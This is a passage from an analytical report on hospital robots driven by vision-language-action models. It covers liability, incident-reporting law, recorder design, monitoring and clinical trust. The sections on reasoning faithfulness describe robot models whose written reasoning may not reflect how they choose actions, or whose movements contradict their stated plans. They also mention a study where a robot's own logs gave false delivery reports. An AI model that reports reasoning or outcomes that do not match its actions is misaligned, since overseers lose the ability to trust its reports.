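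Operators can adapt to a short delay by slowing down, but not in an emergency. If the gripper and a patient's face are approaching each other at 50 centimetres per second, the gap shrinks by 15 centimetres during a 300-millisecond delay before the stop command takes effect. The robot therefore needs a local stop that works without a command from the control room.

The connection may also fail completely. *Prompt2Auto* (2025) demonstrates a robot that detects the interruption and finishes the current movement by itself instead of stopping. If a patient is half turned, finishing may well be safer. But if the operator took over because the VLA model was failing, control should not return to that model when the connection is lost. A simpler backup program would have to bring the patient to a safe position.

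### Responsibility for what nobody could have stopped

According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization still recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The article calls the assumption behind this advice fragile, because clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention must oversee the software as well as care for patients.

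When supervision fails, the supervisor may get the blame. A commentary by the health technology outlet HLTH (2026) uses the term "liability sink" for a clinician who is held responsible for a system she had no real chance to control. A nurse officially supervising a robot from 30 seconds away would be in that position if the gripper hit a patient's mouth.

The American Medical Association proposes a fairer division in a nonbinding framework from October 2026. As Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, the maker who set the arm's speed should be accountable for the blow to the mouth, perhaps with the hospital that approved it. A nurse who ignored a choking alarm for five minutes when there was no other emergency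 would bear some responsibility for the injury from choking.

HLTH recommends placing human checks just before irreversible acts and leaving the rest to monitoring, because constant sign-offs leave too little attention for each one. In task B, that means before the patient drinks, when a nurse can check that ordinary water is safe for her without having to react quickly.

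## Failure reporting: what is recorded, to whom it goes and what is missed

To work out who was responsible for an injury, or to prevent another, people need to know what the robot did. Hospitals and makers learn of many failures but must by law report only some. A *reportable event* is one that a hospital, maker or employer must describe to a named recipient, usually a regulator, within a set time.

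Four kinds of event matter here, and some events belong to more than one kind:

- *Harm*: in task C, the robot turns a patient too far, and she falls out of bed and breaks her hip.
- *Malfunction*: in task B, the gripper opens before the patient has hold of the cup.
- *Near miss*: in task C, the arm slips halfway through the turn and a nurse catches the patient.
- *Mere task failure*: in task A, the robot leaves a box of gloves at the wrong station.

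Harm can also occur without a malfunction, as when a robot smoothly hands water to a patient who cannot swallow it safely.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications, which include every claim on the label, or otherwise perform as intended. This definition works well for an infusion pump but less well for a VLA model. If the label claims that the robot completes 95 per cent of handovers, its maker could argue that dropping one cup in twenty is within the specification. FDA could reply that a robot that drops a cup is not performing as intended, but the maker is the first to decide whether to report it.

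### Reporting to FDA

The main US duties for medical devices appear in FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. Importers have similar duties to makers.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or nursing home | A death | FDA and the maker | 10 work days |
| Hospital or nursing home | A serious injury | The maker, or FDA if the maker is unknown | 10 work days |
| Maker | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
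| Maker | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 work days |

A serious injury is one that threatens life, permanently damages the body, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A broken hip would normally qualify, as would a life-threatening lung infection after a drink, but a bruise or a soaked gown would not. Injured staff count as patients under this rule, so a hospital must also report when a device permanently damages a nurse's hand.

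The hospital's ten days to report an event start when its "medical personnel" learn of it. That term covers licensed or certified staff, people with a professional diploma, those who handle complaints, and their supervisors. If only a cleaner sees the robot pull a patient off balance, the ten days have not started. Care homes that offer no skilled nursing, hospice care or rehabilitation probably fall outside the definition of a nursing home and so have no duty to report.

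If a robot malfunctions and a nurse catches the slipping patient, the hospital may report the near miss but does not have to. The maker must report the malfunction if it would be likely to cause a serious injury next time, but only after learning of it, which may never happen if the ward tells nobody.

A robot that sends its logs to the maker could close this gap. According to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* (as of June 2026), the duty to report covers information "from any source". But a maker counts as aware of an event only when one of its employees has the information. A log that nobody opens probably does not count, which gives the maker a reason not to look. Once it knows of a reportable event, the maker must investigate the cause and submit any information it has or can get by testing the device. For a VLA model, that would include the logs.

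### European and British rules

EU device law covers near misses more fully. Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation requires makers to report *serious incidents*, which include malfunctions that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. The case in which the nurse caught the patient would therefore count. The maker must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration and 2 days for a serious threat to public health.

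Makers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. For example, a rise in spilled drinks could be reportable even if no single spill was. The regulation requires EU countries to encourage hospitals and patients to report, but lets each country decide whether to make reporting mandatory for hospitals.

US law requires reports of more injuries that occur without a malfunction than EU law does. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a device can contribute to an injury through its design, its labelling or a user's error. If a robot correctly gives a drink to a patient who cannot swallow safely, and the patient develops a serious lung infection, the infection is reportable. In the EU, the maker could argue that it need not report the infection because nothing was wrong with the device. A regulator might answer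 that the instructions should have told staff to check whether the patient could swallow.

Great Britain has had similar definitions and the same three deadlines since June 2025, and reports go to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Clinicians and patients can also report problems with devices through the agency's Yellow Card scheme. In England, NHS staff record safety events, including ones that could have caused harm but did not, in a national service called Learn from Patient Safety Events.

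The EU's AI Act adds little where patients are injured. Better Regulation's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* sets out that providers of high-risk systems have up to 15 days to report a serious incident. But for medical devices, Article 73 limits these reports to infringements of fundamental rights, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). A provider would therefore report a patient's broken hip only to the device authority, but might have to file a report under the AI Act if a robot consistently served disabled patients last.

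The Commission's September 2025 draft guidance interprets the hospital's duty to tell the provider "immediately" as within 24 hours. This duty can hardly apply to AI in medical devices before the postponed high-risk rules take effect in August 2028, and even then it would not cover a class I robot that turns patients.

### Robots that are not medical devices

The supply robot in task A is probably not a medical device, so the device rules do not apply to it. Suppose it knocks over a visitor, who breaks her hip. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to report a worker's death within 8 hours and admission to hospital within 24 hours, but the visitor is not a worker. Makers of consumer products must report dangerous defects, but a machine sold only to hospitals is probably not a consumer product. The hospital would record the accident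 in its own system, but the maker might not learn of it until contacted by a lawyer.

In Great Britain, the hospital would have to report the visitor's fracture to the Health and Safety Executive, because the workplace rules also cover specified injuries to members of the public on hospital premises. A near miss would usually stay in the hospital's own records.

EU machinery law requires makers to inform the authorities when they find that a machine presents a risk, but it has no equivalent of the 15-day report on each serious incident. Article 73 of the AI Act would have required such reports for some learned systems, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the Act where that article does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, and these will cover only high-risk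 AI.

The next table shows how the rules apply to six events. Where it lists only the hospital's own record, local or national rules may add other duties.

| Event | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A: box left at the wrong station | No outside report | No outside report |
| A: visitor knocked down, hip broken | Hospital's own record | Hospital's own record; the maker informs the authorities if it finds that the robot presents a risk |
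| B, robot sold as a waiter: patient inhales water and nearly dies | Hospital's own record | As above |
| B, robot sold as a disability aid: the same injury | Hospital tells the maker; maker tells FDA | Maker tells the device authority, if it accepts that the device or its instructions were at fault |
| C: nurse catches a slipping patient | Maker tells FDA, if it hears of the event and thinks a serious injury likely next time | Maker tells the device authority, if it hears of the event |
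| C: patient falls and breaks her hip | Hospital tells the maker; maker tells FDA | Maker tells the device authority |

The two middle rows differ only in what the maker claims in its brochure. A hospital can remove this difference by contract, by requiring the maker of any robot that works near patients to accept and investigate failure reports as if the robot were a medical device.

### What the reports on surgical robots show

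The longest record of robots harming patients is in MAUDE, FDA's public database of suspected device problems. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) analysed its reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. Surgeons controlled these robots by hand, so the study provides no evidence about learned controllers, but it shows what such a database can and cannot establish.

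The team found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. In 1,557 cases, broken or burnt pieces of an instrument fell into the patient. The category closest to a dangerous movement by a VLA model is unintended operation, such as an instrument moving uncontrollably or switching itself on. It accounted for 1,078 reports, with 52 injuries and two deaths (the abstract gives a slightly lower share of reports than the main text).

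This study is the source of the claim that reports about surgical robots rose 32-fold. Quoted alone, that figure is badly misleading about the danger to each patient, because it measures the rise in the absolute number of reports since 2006, and surgeons were using the robots much more by the end of the period. Reports per 100,000 operations averaged about 550 between 2004 and 2011 and peaked at about 1,000 in 2013, less than double that average. Deaths and injuries stayed roughly level from 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 operations.

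The number of reports depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = n \times h \times q$$

The expected number of reports is $nhq$, where $n$ is the number of times people use the robot, $h$ is the harm rate per use, and $q$ is the share of harms that somebody reports. MAUDE contains only the reports, not these three quantities. If reports double, the robot may have become twice as dangerous, hospitals may be using it twice as often, or staff may be reporting twice the share of harms.

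Alemzadeh and colleagues could estimate rates only because the manufacturer published how many operations its robots performed. They treated these rates as lower bounds because of underreporting. Reports often lacked basic details such as the type of surgery, which was missing from 46 per cent of them. Senders had filed 160 reports as a malfunction or as "other" even though the reports described an injury to a patient.

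About 98 per cent of the reports came from manufacturers and distributors, because the rules have hospitals report serious injuries to the manufacturer, which then reports to FDA. FDA therefore learns about most events from the company with the most to lose. The law slightly reduces the company's risk in reporting, since a report does not count as an admission that the device caused the injury.

For hospital delivery robots, the gap is the reverse: from Diligent Robotics' figures, outsiders know $n$ and almost nothing about the rest.

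### How well databases capture AI faults

Later studies searched MAUDE for reports on devices that use machine learning. Lyell and colleagues (2023) found 266 safety events between 2015 and 2021, most of which concerned the data going into the device. Babic and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports between 2010 and 2023 for 823 AI devices. A few products accounted for most of these reports, and the average was little more than one report per device in up to 14 years. Most of these devices may be very safe, but failures may also go unreported, for example when a radiologist sees an algorithm miss a tumour and simply corrects the finding.

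Babic and colleagues argue that the system suits conventional devices better than AI, because it has no good way to record that a model performs worse as patients or conditions change. The problem would be similar for a VLA model. Suppose a robot drops a cup because a blanket hides the patient's hand. The maker tests the gripper, cameras and motors, finds them all working, and closes the case with "no fault found". The report would be accurate, but it would not tell other hospitals that a blanket covering the patient's hand can cause this failure.

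There appears to be no public collection of incidents with hospital delivery or care robots, which doesn't mean that few occur. Workplace records offer some indication of the risk. Sanders and colleagues (2024) found 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in severe injury reports to OSHA. Mobile robots were involved in 23 of them and mainly broke people's legs and feet. The people injured were workers, who are usually stronger and quicker than patients.

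In April 2022 the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in the software behind the TUG, a hospital delivery robot. An attacker could have used them to steer the robots or watch patients through their cameras. The maker fixed the flaws, and Cynerio knew of no attack that had used them. Outside researchers found the flaws before anyone was hurt, which rarely happens when reporting is based on injuries.

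### What a robot's event recorder should keep

Aircraft and many cars carry event recorders, which save data from the period around an accident. A recorder for a VLA robot would need to save the following data, all timestamped by the same clock.

| What to record | What investigators could find out |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings, and the random numbers behind each action chunk | Whether they can reproduce the movement, and which other robots share the fault |
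| The instruction as spoken, the robot's transcript, and the speaker's role | Whether the robot misheard "no" as "now" |
| Camera images and force readings | Whether a blanket hid the patient's hand, or the model was using an old image |
| The movement the model proposed and the one the arm made | Whether the model or the arm's controller went wrong |
| Each decision by the safety layer, and each alarm | Whether the layer altered the command, and whether the failure detector noticed |
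| What people did, and when | How soon a nurse pressed the stop button |
| The patient's condition over the following days | Whether a smooth delivery led to a lung infection |

The last row is the hardest to fill because the information is in the patient's notes, not in the robot. The recorder must be separate from the model, because a log of the model's own output would repeat errors like the false delivery reports in the Nebraska study.

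Car recorders save only a short period before a crash because the crash triggers the recording. When a patient silently inhales water, there is no such event to start a recording, and her infection appears days later. The robot therefore has to keep recordings of ordinary handovers too, perhaps for 30 days. Two cameras that each save ten 100-kilobyte images a second would produce 120 megabytes during a one-minute handover. At 100 drinks a day, that comes to 360 gigabytes over 30 days, which fits on an ordinary disk.

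EU law will require part of this record. Under the AI Act, providers and users of high-risk systems must keep automatic logs for at least six months. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require software-based safety systems to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. Makers must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years. These machinery records serve only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies with the law, so a hospital that wants to see them should require access in its contract.

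### Patient privacy

A complete record of a handover includes video of a patient in bed. The video may show her undressed, capture a conversation with her doctor, and include the patient in the next bed, who never agreed to have a robot. Nurses may dislike the video too, because it shows how quickly they responded. A nurse who expects her manager to watch every recording may hesitate to press the stop button or report a near miss.

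Much of the record consists of joint angles, forces, model versions and safety layer decisions, which reveal almost nothing about a patient's private life, so the maker can keep them for years. The hospital could store images on its own computers, delete them after 30 days unless someone reports a problem, and log everyone who views them. Software can blur faces, but investigators may need to see whether the gripper touched the patient's mouth, so it is better to blur only bystanders and let a small number of investigators see the patient's face.

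The robot's legal status also affects what a hospital can share with its maker after an accident. US privacy rules allow a hospital to give patient information to the maker of an FDA-regulated product for safety reporting. A supply robot is probably not such a product, so the hospital needs another legal basis before it sends the maker a video of an accident. If it has none, the maker may have to look for the cause without the most useful evidence.

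### Crash reporting for automated vehicles

Reporting rules are stricter for automated vehicles. Since June 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance. The order applies if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company must still report if the software handed control to the driver at the last moment. A revision in June 2025 gave companies five days to report serious crashes and let them report less serious ones monthly.

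The 30-second rule would transfer well to hospitals because nobody has to decide first whether the machine was to blame. For task C, a hospital could report every fall or fracture that happens within a day of a robot turning the patient. For task B, it could report every lung infection that happens within a few days of a robot giving the patient a drink. Most of those infections would have other causes, so the hospital would need to compare their rate with the rate among similar patients who got their drinks from nurses.

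NHTSA's data have some of the same weaknesses as MAUDE. Under the order, NHTSA does not collect the number of miles driven, so crash counts alone cannot show which company's cars are safer. Companies whose cars transmit more data learn of more crashes and so may look worse.

A mandatory report can also leave out the most important part. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The car's attempt to reach a safe state had made the injury worse, and a robot that stops or retreats halfway through turning a patient could also cause harm. Reports on hospital robots should therefore include what the robot did after the first contact,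 and the regulator should be able to compare them with the recorder's data.

### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, FDA asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after sale (quoted by Innolitics). It suggests monitoring devices by repeating the benchmark tests at intervals, having independent clinicians review samples of real cases, and watching for a decline in performance. FDA had already asked in September 2025 how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

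Innolitics, a consultancy, strongly supports accepting less study before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, and proposed this to FDA in 2024. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of people, months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. It also says that the cost of studies can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the answer, but its argument about testing only one version is sound, since a maker cannot repeat its full trials for every version of a VLA model. Delay also harms patients on short-staffed wards.

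The main objection is that early failures harm patients. Suppose 100 robots each serve 100 drinks a day, and the harm rate is one in 10,000, ten times what the maker expected. The fleet then harms one patient a day. Suppose also that the maker withdraws the robot after receiving five reports, staff report only one harm in five, and each report takes two weeks to arrive. On average, about 25 patients are harmed by the time staff send the fifth report, and another 14 before it arrives, for a total of about 39.

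If the first fleet has ten robots instead of 100, the total falls to about 26 because fewer patients are harmed during the delay. If the fleet stays at 100 but staff report every harm, the total falls to about 19. Doing both reduces it to about six. In this example, better reporting helps more than a smaller first fleet. It is also harder to achieve, because the maker can choose the fleet's size, but a silent lung infection may go unnoticed.

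FDA's three kinds of monitoring suit software better than robots, because a computer can rerun a text benchmark every night, but somebody has to refill the cup and reset the bed after each robot trial. If clinicians review 1 per cent of the handovers in the example, they will watch 100 videos a day and see a harmful handover about every 100 days, which they may not recognise. Reviewing videos in which the force sensor or failure detector registered something unusual would be more efficient, but it would still miss a smooth handover to the wrong patient.

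FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Farooq and colleagues found general vision-language models poor at warning of danger in time. A model that reviews recordings afterwards does not have to respond in time, so it may do better, but it would need testing on recordings with known outcomes before anyone relied on it.

Monitoring also takes up hospitals' time. In comments reported by 24x7 Magazine, the American Hospital Association urged the FDA not to make it "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", and pointed to disparities between hospitals. The wards with the fewest nurses have the most to gain from a robot but are the least likely to notice its failures. If approval depends on monitoring, the maker should pay for it, and a hospital that cannot monitor the robot should not be among the first users.

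Lenz thinks the FDA might also need new legal authority for some of the monitoring in this exchange. Lenz notes that current quality rules require makers to verify a released device again after a design change, but a generative device's performance may drift without one. Earlier FDA guidance said that data gathered after sale might settle remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

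That guidance concerned effectiveness, which for robots is usefully separated from safety. A maker could reasonably leave some uncertainty about whether the robot saves nurses time or how often it fails to find the cup, because staff notice and can correct such failures. Uncertainty about how often it injures people is harder to justify. In task A, injuries are usually visible and the robot's low speed limits the harm, so a hospital could start with a few robots and modest evidence. In task B, the maker would first need a way to detect silent inhalation, or would have to exclude patients at risk of it. In task C, the first sign of a fault may be a broken hip, but the maker can find many such faults beforehand by having the robot turn weighted dummies.

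## Clinical trust: what evidence would justify it

A nurse who leaves a robot to hand a patient a drink relies on tests, safeguards and incident reports that other people produced. Her confidence in the robot is a poor guide to whether it is safe, because a robot that moves smoothly and speaks politely can still be dangerous.

*Acceptance* is willingness to have the robot around, as when a patient is happy for it to bring her water. *Reliance* is acting on the expectation that the robot will do its task, as when a nurse leaves the room during a handover. *Trust* is the attitude behind such reliance, though philosophers disagree about whether people can have this attitude toward a machine. *Trustworthiness* is deserving trust, whether or not anyone feels it. *Warranted trust*, as used here, is reliance in proportion to how dependable tests and experience have shown the robot to be for that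 task.

The amount of checking is a practical measure of that strength. Suppose a nurse spends half a minute before each of 100 daily drinks confirming that the patient may have it, and catches nine in ten of the unsafe ones. If the robot would otherwise give an unsafe drink once in 500 handovers, her 50 minutes of checking a day prevent one unsafe drink every five or six days. If the rate is one in 50,000, the same work prevents one about every 18 months, and her patients might gain more if she spent the time with them. She cannot tell from a week's experience which robot she has, because even the worse one has about a one in four chance of handing over all 700 drinks safely.

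### Can anyone trust a machine?

Hatherley argues in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. A burglar who has seen a homeowner leave at nine every Monday can rely on her to do it again, but he does not trust her the way a patient trusts his doctor of 15 years. Some philosophers say the difference is that the patient counts on the doctor's goodwill, while others say that trust places an obligation on the person trusted. Software has no goodwill, and it makes little sense to blame it for a wrong diagnosis, so people hold the designers, the clinician or the hospital responsible.

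The philosopher Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, argues that at least one account of trust allows medical AI to be trustworthy. Other philosophers define trust as reliance with little monitoring, which doesn't require goodwill from the trusted party. By that definition, a hospital trusts its robot more each time it removes a layer of supervision.

For a nurse deciding whether to leave the room, this is largely a dispute about words. But Hatherley's point about blame matters in practice, because if the robot cannot have an obligation to the patient, a person or an organisation must.

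Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base trust on reliability. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a program's results if a reliable process produced them, even if nobody can follow the computation. They accept four kinds of evidence for reliability:

- comparisons with known solutions and with real data;
- tests of whether a result reflects the problem or only a quirk of the model;
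- a record of past successes and failures;
- the judgement of experts.

Robot makers could supply all four. Durán and Jongsma add that the same system can be more reliable in one hospital than in another, so a hospital needs more than a good record elsewhere to justify trusting it.

They also hold that a reliable result does not by itself justify acting on it. A program may correctly find that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both are putting safety first. Somebody has to deliberate before the result leads to treatment. In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also stress the gap between justified belief and justified action.

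A VLA model's output is the movement itself, so the nurse has no time for that deliberation once the robot starts. She has to decide beforehand whether this patient should have this drink now.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives a more specific account, which ties trust to a contract, meaning a stated expectation about what the system will do. "I trust the robot" is therefore incomplete until the speaker says what she trusts it to do. The narrow safety claim for task B, in which the cup has a lid and the patient is awake and sitting up, could serve as such a contract.

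"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A nurse who trusts a robot because of its friendly face may happen to be right, but she would trust a worse robot with the same face just as much. An experiment could test for warranted trust by making the robot worse without telling the nurses and checking whether they rely on it less.

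### The argument from opacity

These accounts support an argument about what a clinician's trust can rest on:

1. A clinician cannot inspect the reasons for a VLA model's movements.
2. So her trust cannot rest on those reasons.
3. It has to rest on evidence of performance, on independent checks of that evidence, and on people who answer for the robot.

Some VLA models seem to be counterexamples to the first premise, because they write out their reasoning before they act. A robot might display "the patient is leaning forward, so hold the cup still". A nurse who reads this will naturally assume it explains what the arm does next.

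*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt a model's written reasoning. It calls such reasoning *functional* if it improves the model's actions, and *faithful* if it reflects how the model chose them. The study used two versions of Alpamayo, a VLA model for driving, one of which had received extra training with rewards. An annotator compared their reasoning on 200 samples. The extra training often brought the planned path closer to an expert driver's even where the reasoning had stayed the same or become worse.

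That result does not prove that the model's reasoning has no effect on its actions, and Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive. A stricter test is to change the reasoning text and check whether the action changes to match. Replacing "keep lane" with "turn right", for example, should make a faithful model plan a right turn. Such interventions are impractical as a training goal, so the team trained a second network to check whether the scene, the reasoning and the action agree. Training with this critic made the model 1.6 times as responsive to rare, artificially altered scenes as a leading rival. But agreement is only a minimum requirement, because a model can produce reasoning that fits the scene and the action while computing the action some other way.

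*Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a robot model's actions depend on its written reasoning in simulated tasks. It makes the model act after none, some or all of its reasoning steps, then compares the actions. A large difference means the missing steps mattered. Faithfulness, the degree to which the actions depend on the reasoning, was notably low when the model had written no steps, probably because the model was built on OpenVLA, which acts without written reasoning.

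Even when a written plan accurately reflects a model's reasoning, the robot's movements can fail to carry it out. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes this gap between a model's written plan and the physical outcome of its movements. For example, a bedside robot's screen could read "hold the cup still" while the robot moves the cup towards the patient's mouth.

### Should hospitals demand explanations anyway?

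A maker could add a separate program that explains the VLA model, for example with a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced a movement. Durán and Jongsma object that this program may be as opaque as the model. The doctor still needs a reason to believe that the heat map shows what happened inside the network, even if it looks convincing.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because researchers can test an explanation by changing the part of the scene it highlights and checking whether the robot's movement changes. But the doctor would then trust the explanation because it had passed tests, which is again evidence of performance. Durán and Jongsma are also not quite consistent about transparency. They write that their approach does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

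Explanations are clearly useful after an accident, when engineers have days to find out why the gripper opened. They help a nurse much less during a handover, because an action chunk may last only half a second. An announcement before the robot moves, such as "Ordinary water for Mrs Jones, bed four", would help her more because she can compare it with the sign above the bed. A scanner can also check the name against the patient's wristband, and the safety layer can block the arm if they don't match.

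Durán and Jongsma give MRI scanners as an example of technology that doctors use responsibly without being able to explain it fully. The example supports the case for trusting robot models that clinicians cannot fully explain, but a radiologist can study a strange image before anyone acts on it, and nobody has that chance with a robot's movement.

### Performance, independence and someone to answer

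Performance evidence from the maker alone is not enough, because the maker chooses the test scenes, counts the failures and profits from the result. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could support benchmarking, maintain the test data and conduct parts of the assessment. Innolitics says FDA expects the people who judge a device's outputs to be independent of both its maker and the developer of the underlying model, and would apply the same rule to a language model acting as judge. Independence protects against bias, but an outside assessor can still overlook the same conditions as the maker. If both test the robot only in a sunny room, both will miss failures that occur at night.

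Continued trust in a robot depends partly on someone being answerable for it. If the maker goes bankrupt, nobody will investigate a dropped cup or fix a fault. The robot is as safe the next day as it was before, and its old test results are still true, but they justify less trust with each passing month. A maker that has to pay for injuries also has a stronger reason to find faults, though it may have a reason to hide them too, so independent checks are still necessary.

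With these qualifications, the argument succeeds. Clinicians need to know what others have tested, on whom, and who will act when something goes wrong, but they do not need to understand VLA models.

### Five forms of clinical confirmation

FDA's discussion paper describes five forms of *clinical confirmation*, which Innolitics lists in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure. The table applies them to a robot that hands over drinks.

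| Form | What it would involve in task B | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Running the model on recordings of nurses giving drinks | Whether it selects the right patient and responds to a "no food or drink" sign | Everything after its first departure from what the nurse did |
| Shadow running | Feeding it live images while nurses do the work | The same, with current patients, lighting and staff | The same, and how patients react to a robot |
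| Standardised patients | Handing real cups to trained actors who cough, refuse or grab the arm | A complete handover to a person who responds | Injury to frail skin; silent inhalation of water |
| Clinician adjudication | Having clinicians judge recordings of real handovers | Whether the robot met a clinical standard | Harm that the recording does not capture |
| Prospective study | Serving patients under a plan written beforehand | Effects on hydration, common injuries and nursing time | Very rare harm; later versions of the model |

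The FDA does not think every device needs a prospective study, but it is hard to see how the maker of a robot that touches patients could do without one. Tests with healthy actors can show that the robot stops when somebody says no, but not whether it would tear a frail patient's skin or break a hip.

Judges are harder to blind when they assess robots. Clinicians can judge two written diagnoses without knowing which came from a machine, but in a video of a handover they can see the robot. The organisers could show only the patient before and after, but that would also hide most of what matters. It might be fairer to have the judges score specific events, such as whether the cup touched the patient's face, in recordings of both robots and nurses.

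The judges also need a standard, and Innolitics reports that FDA has tentatively suggested two, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". These may differ considerably for task B. A panel would probably want a swallowing check before every drink, while a median nurse on a busy ward may skip it for patients she knows. A robot that skipped the check as often as she does would be more dangerous, because it does not know the patients.

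Prospective studies have to be large, and Lenz expects sample sizes and statistical analysis to be the main challenge. A study of a few hundred patients could measure how much they drink and how much time nurses save, but it could not show whether serious harm occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 drinks. Researchers should also assign whole wards to the robot or to usual care, because a nurse who gains an hour from the robot may spend it on patients the robot never serves.

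### Where shadow running breaks down

In shadow running, which FDA calls shadow deployment, the device runs alongside real care without affecting it. This suits software that reads X-rays, because its reading of one X-ray doesn't affect the next image. But a robot's movements change what its cameras see next, and in shadow running a nurse makes the movements instead, so the test covers only the situations that follow from a nurse's skilled actions.

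Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how misleading this can be for systems that learn from demonstrations. Suppose a handover has $T$ movements and the model chooses wrongly with probability $\varepsilon$ at each one while the nurse keeps the situation normal. Shadow running then records $\varepsilon T$ wrong choices per handover. In the worst case, the first wrong movement puts a robot working alone into an unfamiliar situation, and every later movement is wrong too. The expected number is then at most

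$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

If a handover takes 100 movements and the model's error rate is one in 1,000, shadow running finds one wrong choice in every ten handovers. A robot working alone could make about five wrong choices in each handover. Many VLA models correct small errors, so the real figure may be far lower, but shadow running cannot measure it.

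It also leaves out part of what the robot would see and feel. If the arm never reaches for the cup, its wrist camera records nothing useful and the patient has no movement to flinch from. In task C, turning a patient in bed, no camera shows how hard the nurse is pushing.

Shadow running works much better for decisions that come before any movement. For each request, the maker can record whether the robot would have offered the drink, refused it or called for help, and compare this with what the nurse did. Clinicians should then review the disagreements, since the nurse will sometimes have been wrong. In task A, carrying supplies, the robot could similarly propose routes and delivery points while a porter does the carrying.

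After shadow running, someone has to let the arm move near a patient. The cautious way is for a nurse to hold down a button throughout, but the patient is now exposed to the robot's mistakes.

### How surgery introduces something new

Surgeons have a comparable framework called IDEAL, first published in 2009 and named after its stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. A team tries a new procedure on one or a few patients, then refines it on a small group while reporting every case. More hospitals then adopt and learn the procedure before a comparative study, usually randomised, tests it against standard treatment. Finally, researchers use registries to look for late or rare harm. Later versions of the framework add a preclinical stage for devices.

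The IDEAL framework suits learned robots rather well because it is designed for procedures that change early on and settle before they are compared with alternatives. A maker could update its model after every few patients in the Development stage, but would have to freeze it for the Assessment stage.

An international group has also written a framework for surgical robots. According to UCLH, the London hospital trust where the framework's first author, Hani Marcus, works, patients helped write it, and it recommends studying the robots' cost and how surgeons interact with them. On a ward, the equivalent would be studying how nurses supervise the robot.

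Humanoid robots have only reached the preclinical stage. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan et al., 2026), a humanoid robot held the camera while a surgeon operated on a cadaver's sinuses. A person remotely controlled the robot, which was strapped to a chair. The surgeon, who had over 15 years' experience, completed the operation with a steady view throughout. But distortions in the image showed that the robot was pressing hard on the surrounding tissue, which would have put a living patient at risk.

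In an interview of about 30 minutes, the surgeon gave three conditions for trusting such a robot: no erratic movements, a warning before it fails, and a controlled way to abort. The surgeon added that even a graceful withdrawal interrupts the operation, because nobody can go on operating without the camera. These conditions are sensible, but they come from one surgeon after one operation.

UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* describes two operations, reported in *Nature* in July 2026, in which surgeons used remotely controlled humanoid robots on large living animals. In one, a robot worked with a human assistant to remove a gallbladder, and in the other, two robots worked side by side. The American College of Surgeons notes that the procedures were slower than standard robotic surgery and needed occasional recalibration. Because people controlled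 the robots in both operations, the results are evidence about the hardware and not about the learned models that might one day control it.

Simulation can test some of what those models would need. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) reports that Mathias Unberath, who also worked on the sinus study, uses digital replicas to test how robots handle unfamiliar situations before the robots enter a physical operating room.

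### The proposal to start with low-risk work

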